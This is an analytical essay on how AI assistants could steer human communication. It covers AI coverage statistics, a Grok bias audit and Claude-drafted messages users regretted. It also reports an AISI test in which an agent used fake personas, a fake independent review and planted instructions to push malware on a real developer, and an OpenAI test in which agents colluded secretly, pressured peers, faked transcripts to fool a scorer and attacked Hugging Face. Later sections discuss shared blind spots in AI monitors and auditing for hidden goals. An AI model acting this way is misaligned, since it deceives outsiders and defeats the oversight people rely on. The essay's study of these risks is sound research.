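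On 30 July 2026, LinkedIn added a button that lets readers mark a post as "seems like AI slop" and announced that it was removing its "enhance your post" tool (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). It replaced the tool with a proofreader that is supposed to leave the writer's voice alone. LinkedIn's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, said the readers' flags would help the company tune its models.

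*Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that readers clicked the button more than a million times in two weeks, and that posts LinkedIn classified as slop were getting 40% fewer views than a few weeks before. The 40% figure is LinkedIn's own measure of its success, and it was given without an error rate for the classification. Someone who writes stiffly without AI could be misclassified and lose readers too.

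Comparing posts from before and after LinkedIn withdrew "enhance your post" wouldn't isolate the tool's effect on public debate, because LinkedIn also changed its ranking and bot detection at about the same time. People who liked the tool can also still use a chatbot. LinkedIn presented the withdrawal as a response to low-quality posts, not to the directional bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in this kind of editing. A company could therefore remove or reintroduce such a bias by accident.

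The table compares the main figures. They measure different things, so averaging them would not produce an estimate of overall coverage.

| Channel | What the AI does | Share | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | Drafts or edits at least part of the paper | 89% | December 2025 | Excess of marker words, by Holzwarth and colleagues |
| ICLR peer reviews | Writes or heavily edits the review | 21% | 2026 conference | Detection software, as cited by Abdulhai and colleagues |
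| LinkedIn posts over 250 words | Writes the whole post | 41% | April to June 2026 | Pangram's detector, on posts its users saw |
| Reddit replies | Writes the reply | About 2% | April to June 2026 | The same |
| Web pages from after ChatGPT's release | Writes or substantially edits the page | 35% | July 2026 | Pangram's detector, used by Bestvater and colleagues |
| LinkedIn feed | Sorts posts | 40% fewer views for posts it classifies as slop | August 2026 | Company figure, reported by Rogelberg |
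| Chatbots in general | Answer requests, including for drafts | 68% or 35% of UK adults weekly | December 2025; 2026 | Surveys by Enock and Margetts and by Ipsos |

In the table, only biomedical papers pass 50% for AI-written or AI-edited text. AI writes a lot of what people publish for strangers but very little of their replies to one another. If private messages follow the same pattern, the gradual argument starts from lower coverage than the public figures suggest. This matters less for the fast argument, which depends on a few engineers and officials, and surveys of the general public can't show how those people handle their mail.

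### How few companies are involved

Coverage varies widely, but a few companies provide much of it. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to a press report cited in *Who's in Charge?* Abdulhai and colleagues put weekly users of all language models at over a billion. If both figures are roughly right, ChatGPT reached about four fifths of all users. Many people use several assistants, though, so this isn't a market share, and it doesn't measure how much of anyone's correspondence ChatGPT handles.

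Users of a platform often can't choose which AI assistant they use there. For example, anyone who presses "Explain this post" on X gets an explanation from Grok, even if they prefer another assistant.

A provider's AI also reaches a larger share of relationships than of people. Suppose 60% of the people in an organisation use one company's AI assistant and the rest use none. If they correspond at random, at least one person uses the assistant in 84% of pairs, and both do in 36%. A bias in that company's model could therefore affect most working relationships in the organisation.

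Having more providers would help less if their systems made the same mistakes. The models in Tsirtsis and colleagues' editing audit had largely similar biases, possibly because their developers trained them on much of the same internet text. An organisation that spread its correspondence across several of them could still find most of it biased in the same direction. Measurement has a similar weakness, because the figures for both LinkedIn and the web as a whole depend on Pangram's software, and an error in it could distort both. Holzwarth and colleagues' count of marker words, though, doesn't rely on a detector.

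### How Grok explains posts about abortion

Bias in a deployed feature is easier to study when the company publishes the feature's instructions, as X did for "Explain this post". In their audit, Tsirtsis and colleagues had Grok explain each of 78 posts about abortion five times. Each explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as for, against or neutral.

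Grok was more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, by an estimated 24 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 38). It also contradicted pro-choice posts slightly more often, with 10% of its claims about them taking the other side, compared with 4% for pro-life posts. Most of the bias therefore came from how often Grok agreed with each side's posts. A reader would find this hard to notice, because an explanation that supports the post she is reading gives her no reason to suspect bias. To detect it, she would have to compare many explanations of posts from both sides.

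When the researchers removed X's guidelines one at a time, the one about "mainstream narratives" accounted for about 20 of the 24 points. Among the others, a guideline to provide only context and background made the claims more neutral, while one to provide relevant scientific studies made fewer of them neutral.

The posts were all from 2016 and covered one topic, and the researchers tested Grok through its API rather than on X. The interval is also wide, so the real difference could be less than half the estimate or more than 1.5 times the estimate. A test with recent posts on a dozen subjects might find that the same guideline favours the left on some and the right on others, depending on which view Grok treats as mainstream.

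An audit of this kind can't settle what X intended, and it doesn't measure how many people read these explanations or whether reading them changed anyone's mind. Testing whether they changed minds would require an experiment on X in which some users saw explanations written with the guideline and others saw explanations written without it.

The method would also work less well on a misaligned AI. The researchers could trace this bias because it came from a sentence they could delete. If a model had acquired a goal of its own in training, the bias might remain even after they deleted every guideline, and they would not know whether it came from that goal or from a quirk in the training data.

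### Messages that people regretted sending

Audits examine what an AI writes, but its users sometimes describe what happened next. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for such descriptions in 1.5 million conversations with Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read and rate the conversations, then worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

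In one group, users had Claude write their romantic messages, often over 50 to 100 exchanges. Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis and advice on timing, such as waiting three to four hours before replying. The users asked "what should I say", apparently sent the text with few or no changes, and came back for the next message. Claude did nearly everything an AI intermediary can do for a sender, while the recipients presumably thought they were getting to know the user.

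Some people who sent messages that Claude had drafted came back and said they regretted it. They felt the messages were inauthentic and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Unlike the participants in the editing experiments, these people were writing to someone who mattered to them, but they still noticed the problem only after sending the message.

In 0.018% of the study's conversations, or about 270 of 1.5 million, users took an action that showed signs of conflicting with their own values. This category includes regretted messages among other actions, and the study doesn't give a separate rate for them. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume the researchers assume in their illustration, the same rate would mean about 18,000 such conversations a day.

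The true rate is probably higher. People who regret a message have little reason to tell the AI, and those who never realise that it misrepresented them can't. The model that screened out irrelevant conversations also discarded about a tenth of those that showed moderate or severe signs of risk. However, the ratings came from an AI. They were within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly forgiving test on a four-level scale.

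The rate also varied by topic. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those showed a moderate or severe potential for distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The 8% figure is more relevant to personal correspondence than the average across all conversations. However, potential is a much weaker finding than harm, since a person can delegate a difficult message and be glad she did.

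The researchers also looked at conversations that users had rated from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, though the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than others. Training an assistant on such ratings could therefore encourage it to take over more of people's correspondence.

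## Incidents in which AI systems contacted or influenced people in unintended ways

People had asked Claude for the messages they later regretted sending, but in July 2026, AI agents sent messages that nobody had asked for during two separate tests of hacking ability. An agent in a British government test invented people to put pressure on a real software developer. In a test at OpenAI, hundreds of agents used an unauthorised message board to organise an attack on another company. Neither incident involved an AI altering a message on its way from one person to another, so they are relevant to only parts of the argument.

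### A developer who refused

Open-source software is code that anyone can read and propose changes to. Each project has maintainers who decide which changes to accept. If they accept a malicious change, it can spread to everyone who uses the project. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new AI models can do. In one kind of test, it gives an agent a simulated computer network and asks it to find protected data there. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran this kind of test 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its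 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the most serious run began with the agent trying the intended methods and failing. It then noticed that a machine on the simulated network kept connecting to GitHub, a website where developers share code. The agent wrongly assumed that an unrelated project there was part of the challenge and proposed a malicious change to it under an invented identity.

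The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's diagram of what followed. Someone warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, then used a second invented account to say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. In its reasoning, it planned to post this review a few minutes after the denial so the two would look unconnected. It used the first account to thank the second for the "independent verification". The agent also emailed both maintainers under false names and sent them files. A maintainer still refused the change.

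The invented reviewer served the same purpose as a coup plotter's false announcement that the army has already joined him. But a maintainer can read the code and ignore what other people think of it. A night-shift worker who gets a false message that the drivers will strike has nothing similar to inspect and has to ask the drivers. So the maintainer's refusal is evidence against the third premise, that messages change what people believe or do, mainly in cases where the recipient can check the claim directly.

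An incident is also weaker evidence when the AI can choose its victims. If each maintainer had a 95% chance of refusing, an agent that approached 50 of them would have a 92% chance of finding at least one who accepted. An AI that wanted to delay a particular shutdown order would have to deceive the few people in charge of that order, so it couldn't keep trying new people until one accepted.

The agent also tried to bypass human judgement by planting instructions for the AI tools that developers use to read and write code. There is no sign that the attempt worked, but it suggests how high coverage, the first premise, could make people easier to deceive even if their own assistants were well behaved. The more of their mail people let an assistant read and answer, the more an outside AI could gain by misleading the assistant.

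The evidence is mixed on the fifth premise, that nobody notices in time. Outsiders became suspicious within about a day and a half. AISI's security staff noticed only on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, when they saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Once they looked, they stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

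This incident doesn't support the sixth premise, that people can't work around the problem. The agent used GitHub comments, email and a file-transfer service but controlled none of them. It could add false messages but couldn't remove the public warning.

### Whether the agent had a goal of its own

According to Infobae, Anthropic maintains that the model wasn't pursuing goals of its own and stayed focused on the assigned task throughout. If so, the agent wasn't misaligned in the narrow sense used here, because AISI had given it the goal, although nobody had approved the means it used.

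An AI assistant could steer people during ordinary office work without having a hidden plan. Suppose someone asks it to get six colleagues to agree on a meeting date. It could falsely tell each of them that the other five have already accepted. The group would probably settle on the date quickly, and the assistant would have steered them only to finish its task.

AISI's setup made such behaviour more likely. Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, and AISI hadn't instructed it to leave outsiders alone. But AISI adds that in some runs the agent went beyond its task even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

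It is harder to establish whether the agent understood that its targets were real. It called them "personas", as if they were characters in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by AISI researchers, tested how much this mattered. The researchers went back to the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious change and edited the summary of its earlier work to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the agent continue or asked it about the attack. A simulator supplied the internet's responses, so the replays didn't reach anyone.

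After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits in place, it attacked in every replay when the researchers let it continue. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Of the six other models in this experiment, all except Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would cause harm.

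In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The rate fell to 13% when researchers inserted an explicit warning about real people before the attack. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in only 2% of replays, or 5% if it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real, Infobae reports. Anthropic calls this "momentum" because the model's own progress notes made its plan look already validated.

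A warning worked much better in Anthropic's replays than the 16 edits did in AISI's. The agent may have been further into its plan in AISI's replays, which began when it was about to submit the code, but differences in the content of the edits could also explain the difference in results.

Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the behaviour as "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI, although a human maintainer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found was for concluding that the maintainer was simulated.

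This is good evidence that the model's reasoning was skewed. The researchers suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks caused this, but that explanation is more speculative because they didn't have the details of how Anthropic trained the model.

Because an assistant's answers can differ from its behaviour, asking it questions may not reveal whether it will steer people. It may correctly say that a message would mislead someone and still send it. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a milder gap of this kind between models' stated opinions and their edits.

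### How common the behaviour is

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target, but the agent could also come across outsiders such as open-source maintainers. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning when they did not.

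| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

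Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked in any run, but their reasons differed. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it thought an attack would be difficult, so it might attack where that was easier. Opus 5.5 gave a better reason, but it may have worked out what the researchers were testing. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test of their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models' low attack rates reflect better values or a better ability to recognize tests.

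By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. These rates also count attempts to deliver code, which don't always involve lying to a person, and all of them come from hacking challenges. They show that several models will act against outsiders to finish a task, which supports the second premise, that the systems steer, only in a general way. They don't measure how often an email assistant would do anything similar.

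### Seventy thousand messages between agents

One agent in AISI's test left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the accounts and material it had left behind and used them. Something similar happened at OpenAI on a much larger scale.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026.

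On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and intended each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a system OpenAI provided for installing software. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there.

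Most of the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer that would grade their work. They divided the research into projects, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. About 700 agents eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chance of passing. In one message, an agent argued that the recipient had nothing left to lose, that the experiment would save hundreds of others, and that the recipient should honour its commitment. Some agents did break or end their own runs this way.

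METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. They recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their tasks, but took part because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

The board gave these agents something close to the common knowledge that the warehouse workers lacked, so each agent had good reason to expect others to join it. This is partly relevant to Christiano's concern that AI systems might join a revolt once they expected others to join. But these agents were easy to unite, because they came from a small number of models and many had the same impossible problem. METR also didn't investigate whether they would have done something more harmful together.

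No person took part in these conversations, so they aren't evidence of how well the agents would have persuaded people. However, the agents falsified records that people might read. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked actions or results, although all the fakes that METR noticed were small tests. Wherever the agents explained their interest in altering transcripts, they wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people, but a person who relied on such a transcript would also be misled.

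METR's account also has limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential details, though METR says none of the removals it left unexplained were important to its conclusions. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that, while editing, they considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their findings.

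The episode matters most for human communication where people rely on several AI systems to fail independently. If the assistants that summarised the engineer's warning in the earlier example could exchange messages, they could agree to omit it. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but they found a way to communicate within hours. Agents kept using this channel to coordinate the attack until 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access to its systems. This partly supports the fifth premise, because many shutdown decisions could not wait five days. Email assistants have different tools and less reason to look for each other, so it would be worth testing whether they would do the same.

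## Whether a society could notice steering if its checks also run on AI

In the British hacking test, outsiders suspected the attack before the institute running the test did. They could notice it because the malicious code was on a public website. Steering of private messages would leave no such public evidence. A society would have to detect it through general checks such as opinion polls, research, journalism, fact-checking, audits and complaints, and AI now does part of the work in most of these.

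Using AI to check for steering can help, because an AI can read a million messages and spot a pattern that a team of people would never find. It becomes a problem if the checking AI makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks, or if somebody can feed it false material.

### Polls that AI can answer

A poll could reveal steering because it asks people for their opinions directly. If posts about nuclear power become steadily more favourable while people's private opinions stay the same, something else has probably changed the posts. This comparison stops working if AI answers the poll too.

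Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes online surveys by itself. A prompt of about 500 words tells it to act as a person of a certain age, income, education and home state. The agent remembers its earlier answers, moves the mouse like a person and makes typing mistakes. In 6,000 trials of questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people, it made ten errors. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

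Westwood then added a sentence telling the agent never to give answers that were negative towards China. The share of its answers that named China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%. He also calculated how many fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. Each poll had about 1,600 respondents, and between 10 and 52 fake ones would have been enough. Those polls were nearly tied, so a poll on a question with a clear majority would be much harder to reverse.

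Estimates of how often AI answers surveys differ widely. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests for AI on 211 people in person and kept the five that worked best. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's MTurk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some of the online failures may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text.

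Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a lower estimate. The study it covers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of those from MTurk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, which Westwood complains outsiders can't examine. Human fraud may still be the bigger problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry of people who fill in surveys for money and trade MTurk identities.

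Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that passing one survey is much easier than going undetected on a platform that tracks accounts, devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support it. None of their tests caught an agent whose designer knew the tests in advance, but the agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, and each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. That loss would deter a fraudster who wanted the payment, but probably not someone who wanted to change the poll, since 52 such respondents would cost about $324. That person would also have to get 52 accounts into the sample.

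Real people who answer with AI's help are harder to screen out, because they pass every identity check. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34% said they had used AI on open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with such a question, though they may have had reasons other than using AI. If the same assistant rewrites people's posts and words their survey answers, both will tilt the same way, and a pollster looking for a gap between them won't find it.

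Zhang and colleagues found a small case of AI distorting the answers to a survey question about AI. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than people surveyed in person did (2.33 on average, compared with 0.86). After the researchers removed responses that failed their tests, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average.

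### How much the other checks use AI

Traces of AI in most biomedical papers suggest that researchers use it heavily for writing. Help with English does little harm to a paper's measurements. Detection software also attributed a fifth of conference reviews to AI, which is more worrying because a second person is supposed to catch the author's mistakes in review.

Audits of AI often use AI to take the measurements. METR's investigators did so at OpenAI, and in the study of regretted messages, Claude models rated conversations with Claude. If Claude fails to recognize some kind of manipulation when it is the assistant, it may also miss it when it is the rater.

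It is less clear how far fact-checking, journalism and complaints depend on AI. When users press X's "Explain this post" button, an AI takes the place of a fact-checker. Reporters can still telephone a source, but they often learn of a story from an email or document, which may reach them as an AI summary. Complaints depend first on people noticing a problem, and in experiments most writers left the AI's changes in place.

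### Why several AI systems can miss the same thing

Suppose an AI editor slightly strengthens every argument for nuclear power, and an AI monitor classifies the stronger version as neutral. The monitor will report no problem because it shares the editor's error. A second monitor from another company helps only if it makes errors on different texts.

Researchers have measured such errors mostly with exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing would have produced 33%. Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options are tempting to people as well as models. But more accurate models agreed on their mistakes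 more often, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen interviewees at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Many of the rejected applicants may have been weak, but someone with a valid complaint could also be turned away everywhere if 20 offices used AI to decide which complaints deserved attention.

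Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. For yes-or-no questions, their measure comes down to

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

if each model gives only its final answer. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

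Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. These findings are correlations, so they don't establish that similarity caused the higher scores.

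Newer work suggests that the problem persists in recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their errors. They convert the correlation between errors, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would supply the same amount of statistical information:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges raises that number toward a limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so with a correlation of 0.56 even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

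| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three leading models from different companies were right most often, so they are the better choice for everyday grading. But they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. A less accurate model with different faults could therefore be more useful than another leading model for catching a bias the leading models share.

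Shared error can also produce false alarms. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges compare 100 pairs of responses, which gives 1,000 votes. On one type of question, treating all the votes as independent turned a non-significant difference into a significant one in 28% of cases. Auditors who made this mistake could accuse an assistant of a bias the evidence didn't establish.

Running the checks on another kind of AI may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested specialised grading models and found that language models repeated nearly all the errors that one of them made confidently. Its results don't show how much of this overlap comes from shared training and how much from disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

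A more dramatic figure, from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), deserves less weight. The paper reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). By this definition, two forecasters who answered 50% to nearly everything would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both sets of errors would depend almost entirely on the same outcomes. Without a comparison with human forecasters, the correlations are weak evidence of a fault peculiar to AI.

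### A language model as judge and human readers as judges

Two audits of AI writing show what human measurement adds. Tsirtsis and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the stance of Grok's claims about abortion posts, because the classifiers they had built to measure editing bias couldn't handle so many neutral claims. They guided it with five examples of each stance from an older collection of arguments that people had labelled.

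If GPT-5.4 mislabelled a third of the claims supporting abortion rights as neutral background, a true share of 52% would appear as 35%, which is about what the audit found for pro-choice posts. There is no particular reason to believe it did. The comparison between X's guidelines is also more reliable than the individual percentages, because the same judge rated the claims with and without each guideline, and a constant error would affect both sets of ratings. Still, a few people could settle this in a day or two by labelling 200 of the claims without seeing GPT-5.4's labels.

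Röttger and colleagues used human writers and blinded human readers, who gave 2.9 million ratings. No two of the three AI models in the study significantly distorted the same quality in opposite directions, so comparing the models only with one another would have shown small differences and missed most of the distortion. The researchers found it because they had human readers and paragraphs that the same writers had written alone.

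### How many messages an audit needs

The number of messages an audit needs depends mostly on whether the bias affects all of them or only a few. Suppose auditors have pairs of texts, one from before an AI edited it and one from after, and score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The edits vary, and the standard deviation of the change is 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift at the usual 5% significance level, the auditors need about

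7.84 × (standard deviation / average shift)²

pairs. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level with the 80%.

| What the AI does | Average shift the auditors measure | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts every message by 0.02 | 0.02 | 196 |
| The same, but the measuring AI misses nine tenths of the shift | 0.002 | 19,600 |
| Shifts one message in 1,000 by 0.2 | 0.0002 | About 2 million |

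A small university group could easily find a uniform bias. Shared error makes the measured shift ten times smaller, which makes the number of pairs needed a hundred times larger, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. Human readers would need fewer pairs in this case, even if they were much less consistent. If their ratings raised the standard deviation to 0.25 but concealed none of the shift, 1,225 pairs would be enough.

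More data also can't correct an AI judge that consistently errs in one direction. If the judge scores every edited text 0.03 too low, a true shift of +0.02 is measured as −0.01. After about 784 pairs, the auditors would probably report a statistically significant bias in the wrong direction.

Targeted steering is hard to detect because ordinary variation hides it. Instead of looking at the average, the auditors might flag every message that moved by more than 0.2. If ordinary edits follow a bell curve around zero, about 23 in every 1,000 would exceed that limit by chance. The single altered message in each 1,000 would exceed it half the time, so the auditors would investigate roughly 46 ordinary edits for each steered one. They could see that the wording had changed but would have to guess whether the change was deliberate.

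An audit needs far fewer pairs if the auditors know where to look. Suppose the AI alters only messages about shutting a system down, and it alters half of those. An audit limited to such messages would need about 16 pairs instead of 2 million. Auditors could therefore start by collecting originals on the subjects where a misaligned AI would have most to gain. But an audit of shutdown messages would miss an AI that interfered with strikes or elections instead, and it would also miss one that only ever altered a single message.

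The calculation also assumes that somebody kept the original messages. A company that provides a writing assistant can log both the original and the edited version. Outsiders usually see only what people sent, so they have to write test messages themselves. A capable AI might recognise those as tests and not steer them.

### Searching a model for a hidden goal

Researchers can search a model for a goal that would lead it to alter messages, instead of looking for the altered messages themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing the automated systems that score AI answers, even at the user's expense. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. Three found it with the help of the model's training data and tools for examining its internal workings. The fourth team,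 which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

This is encouraging for the companies that build AI, but journalists, regulators and most academics usually have about as much access as the fourth team. The experiment was also easier than a real investigation, because someone had planted a goal and could confirm when the investigators had found it. If investigators searched a real email assistant and found nothing, nobody would know whether it had no hidden goal or the search had been too weak. Later projects have used AI agents as investigators. These agents can examine far more models than people can, but they may share errors with the models they examine.

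Two models can come to share a trait that nobody can find by reading the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, which never mentioned owls, and it began to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies passed on in a similar way, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points.

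If a company built its monitor from the same base model as its assistant and trained it on the assistant's output, the monitor might acquire the assistant's bias, and staff who inspected the training data would see nothing wrong. Using a different base model would probably prevent this, although the monitor and assistant could still share errors for more ordinary reasons. The experiments used traits that researchers had chosen and trained in, so it is uncertain how often a political bias would spread this way by accident.

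### Measures that don't depend on the same AI

Texts written before AI writing tools provide a fixed baseline. Tsirtsis and colleagues used posts from 2016, so they could be sure that no chatbot had edited the originals. Anyone can run the same posts through next year's assistants and see whether the bias has changed. Comparing old posts with new ones works less well. If people's opinions have a standard deviation of 0.25, auditors would need about 2,450 posts from each period to detect a difference of 0.02, and they still wouldn't know whether AI editing or a real shift in opinion had caused it.

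Hiring many human raters is expensive, but even a small number can help a lot. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each AI judge against correct answers separately for each model it judges, and Hossain and colleagues also propose a small set of trusted examples. Auditors could use a few hundred human ratings to estimate how much of a bias the AI judge misses, then have the AI do the remaining ratings. The raters must be people, and auditors can no longer safely assume this online. Over decades, readers might also get used to how AI puts things and stop noticing its slant, so storing some of today's ratings for later comparison would be sensible.

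In-person surveys avoid most of the problems with polls. Westwood thinks samples drawn from postal addresses are probably immune to his attack, because a fake respondent can't volunteer for them. But in-person surveys cost more, and people may be less frank with an interviewer in the room. The surveys also take weeks, so they could detect a slow drift in public opinion but not a false message sent during a decision about whether to shut down an AI.

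If auditors run a model on their own computers, its maker can't change it remotely, so they can repeat a test a year later with exactly the same model. It may still have learned the same biases as other models from the same internet text. But the low correlation between small open models and the leading ones is a reason to include a small one. People would need to check its ratings, because the small models in that study were right only about two thirds of the time.

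Governments could also agree in advance which signs to treat as warnings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators, including deception, manipulation and attempts to avoid shutdown, and six warning levels. At level 1, researchers have seen the signs only in controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, level 4 covers widespread incidents and measurable harm, and level 5 covers a breakdown of control that corrective measures can't reverse.

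Such a scale could make a committee less likely to argue over each ambiguous result until it is too late, as the one in *AI 2027* does. But it counts only incidents that somebody has recognised, so unnoticed steering would not change the level. People could also disagree about which level applies. In July 2026, for example, agents in two controlled tests acted against real people and companies, which doesn't fit clearly into either level 1 or level 2.

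## Offline contact and competing channels as limits

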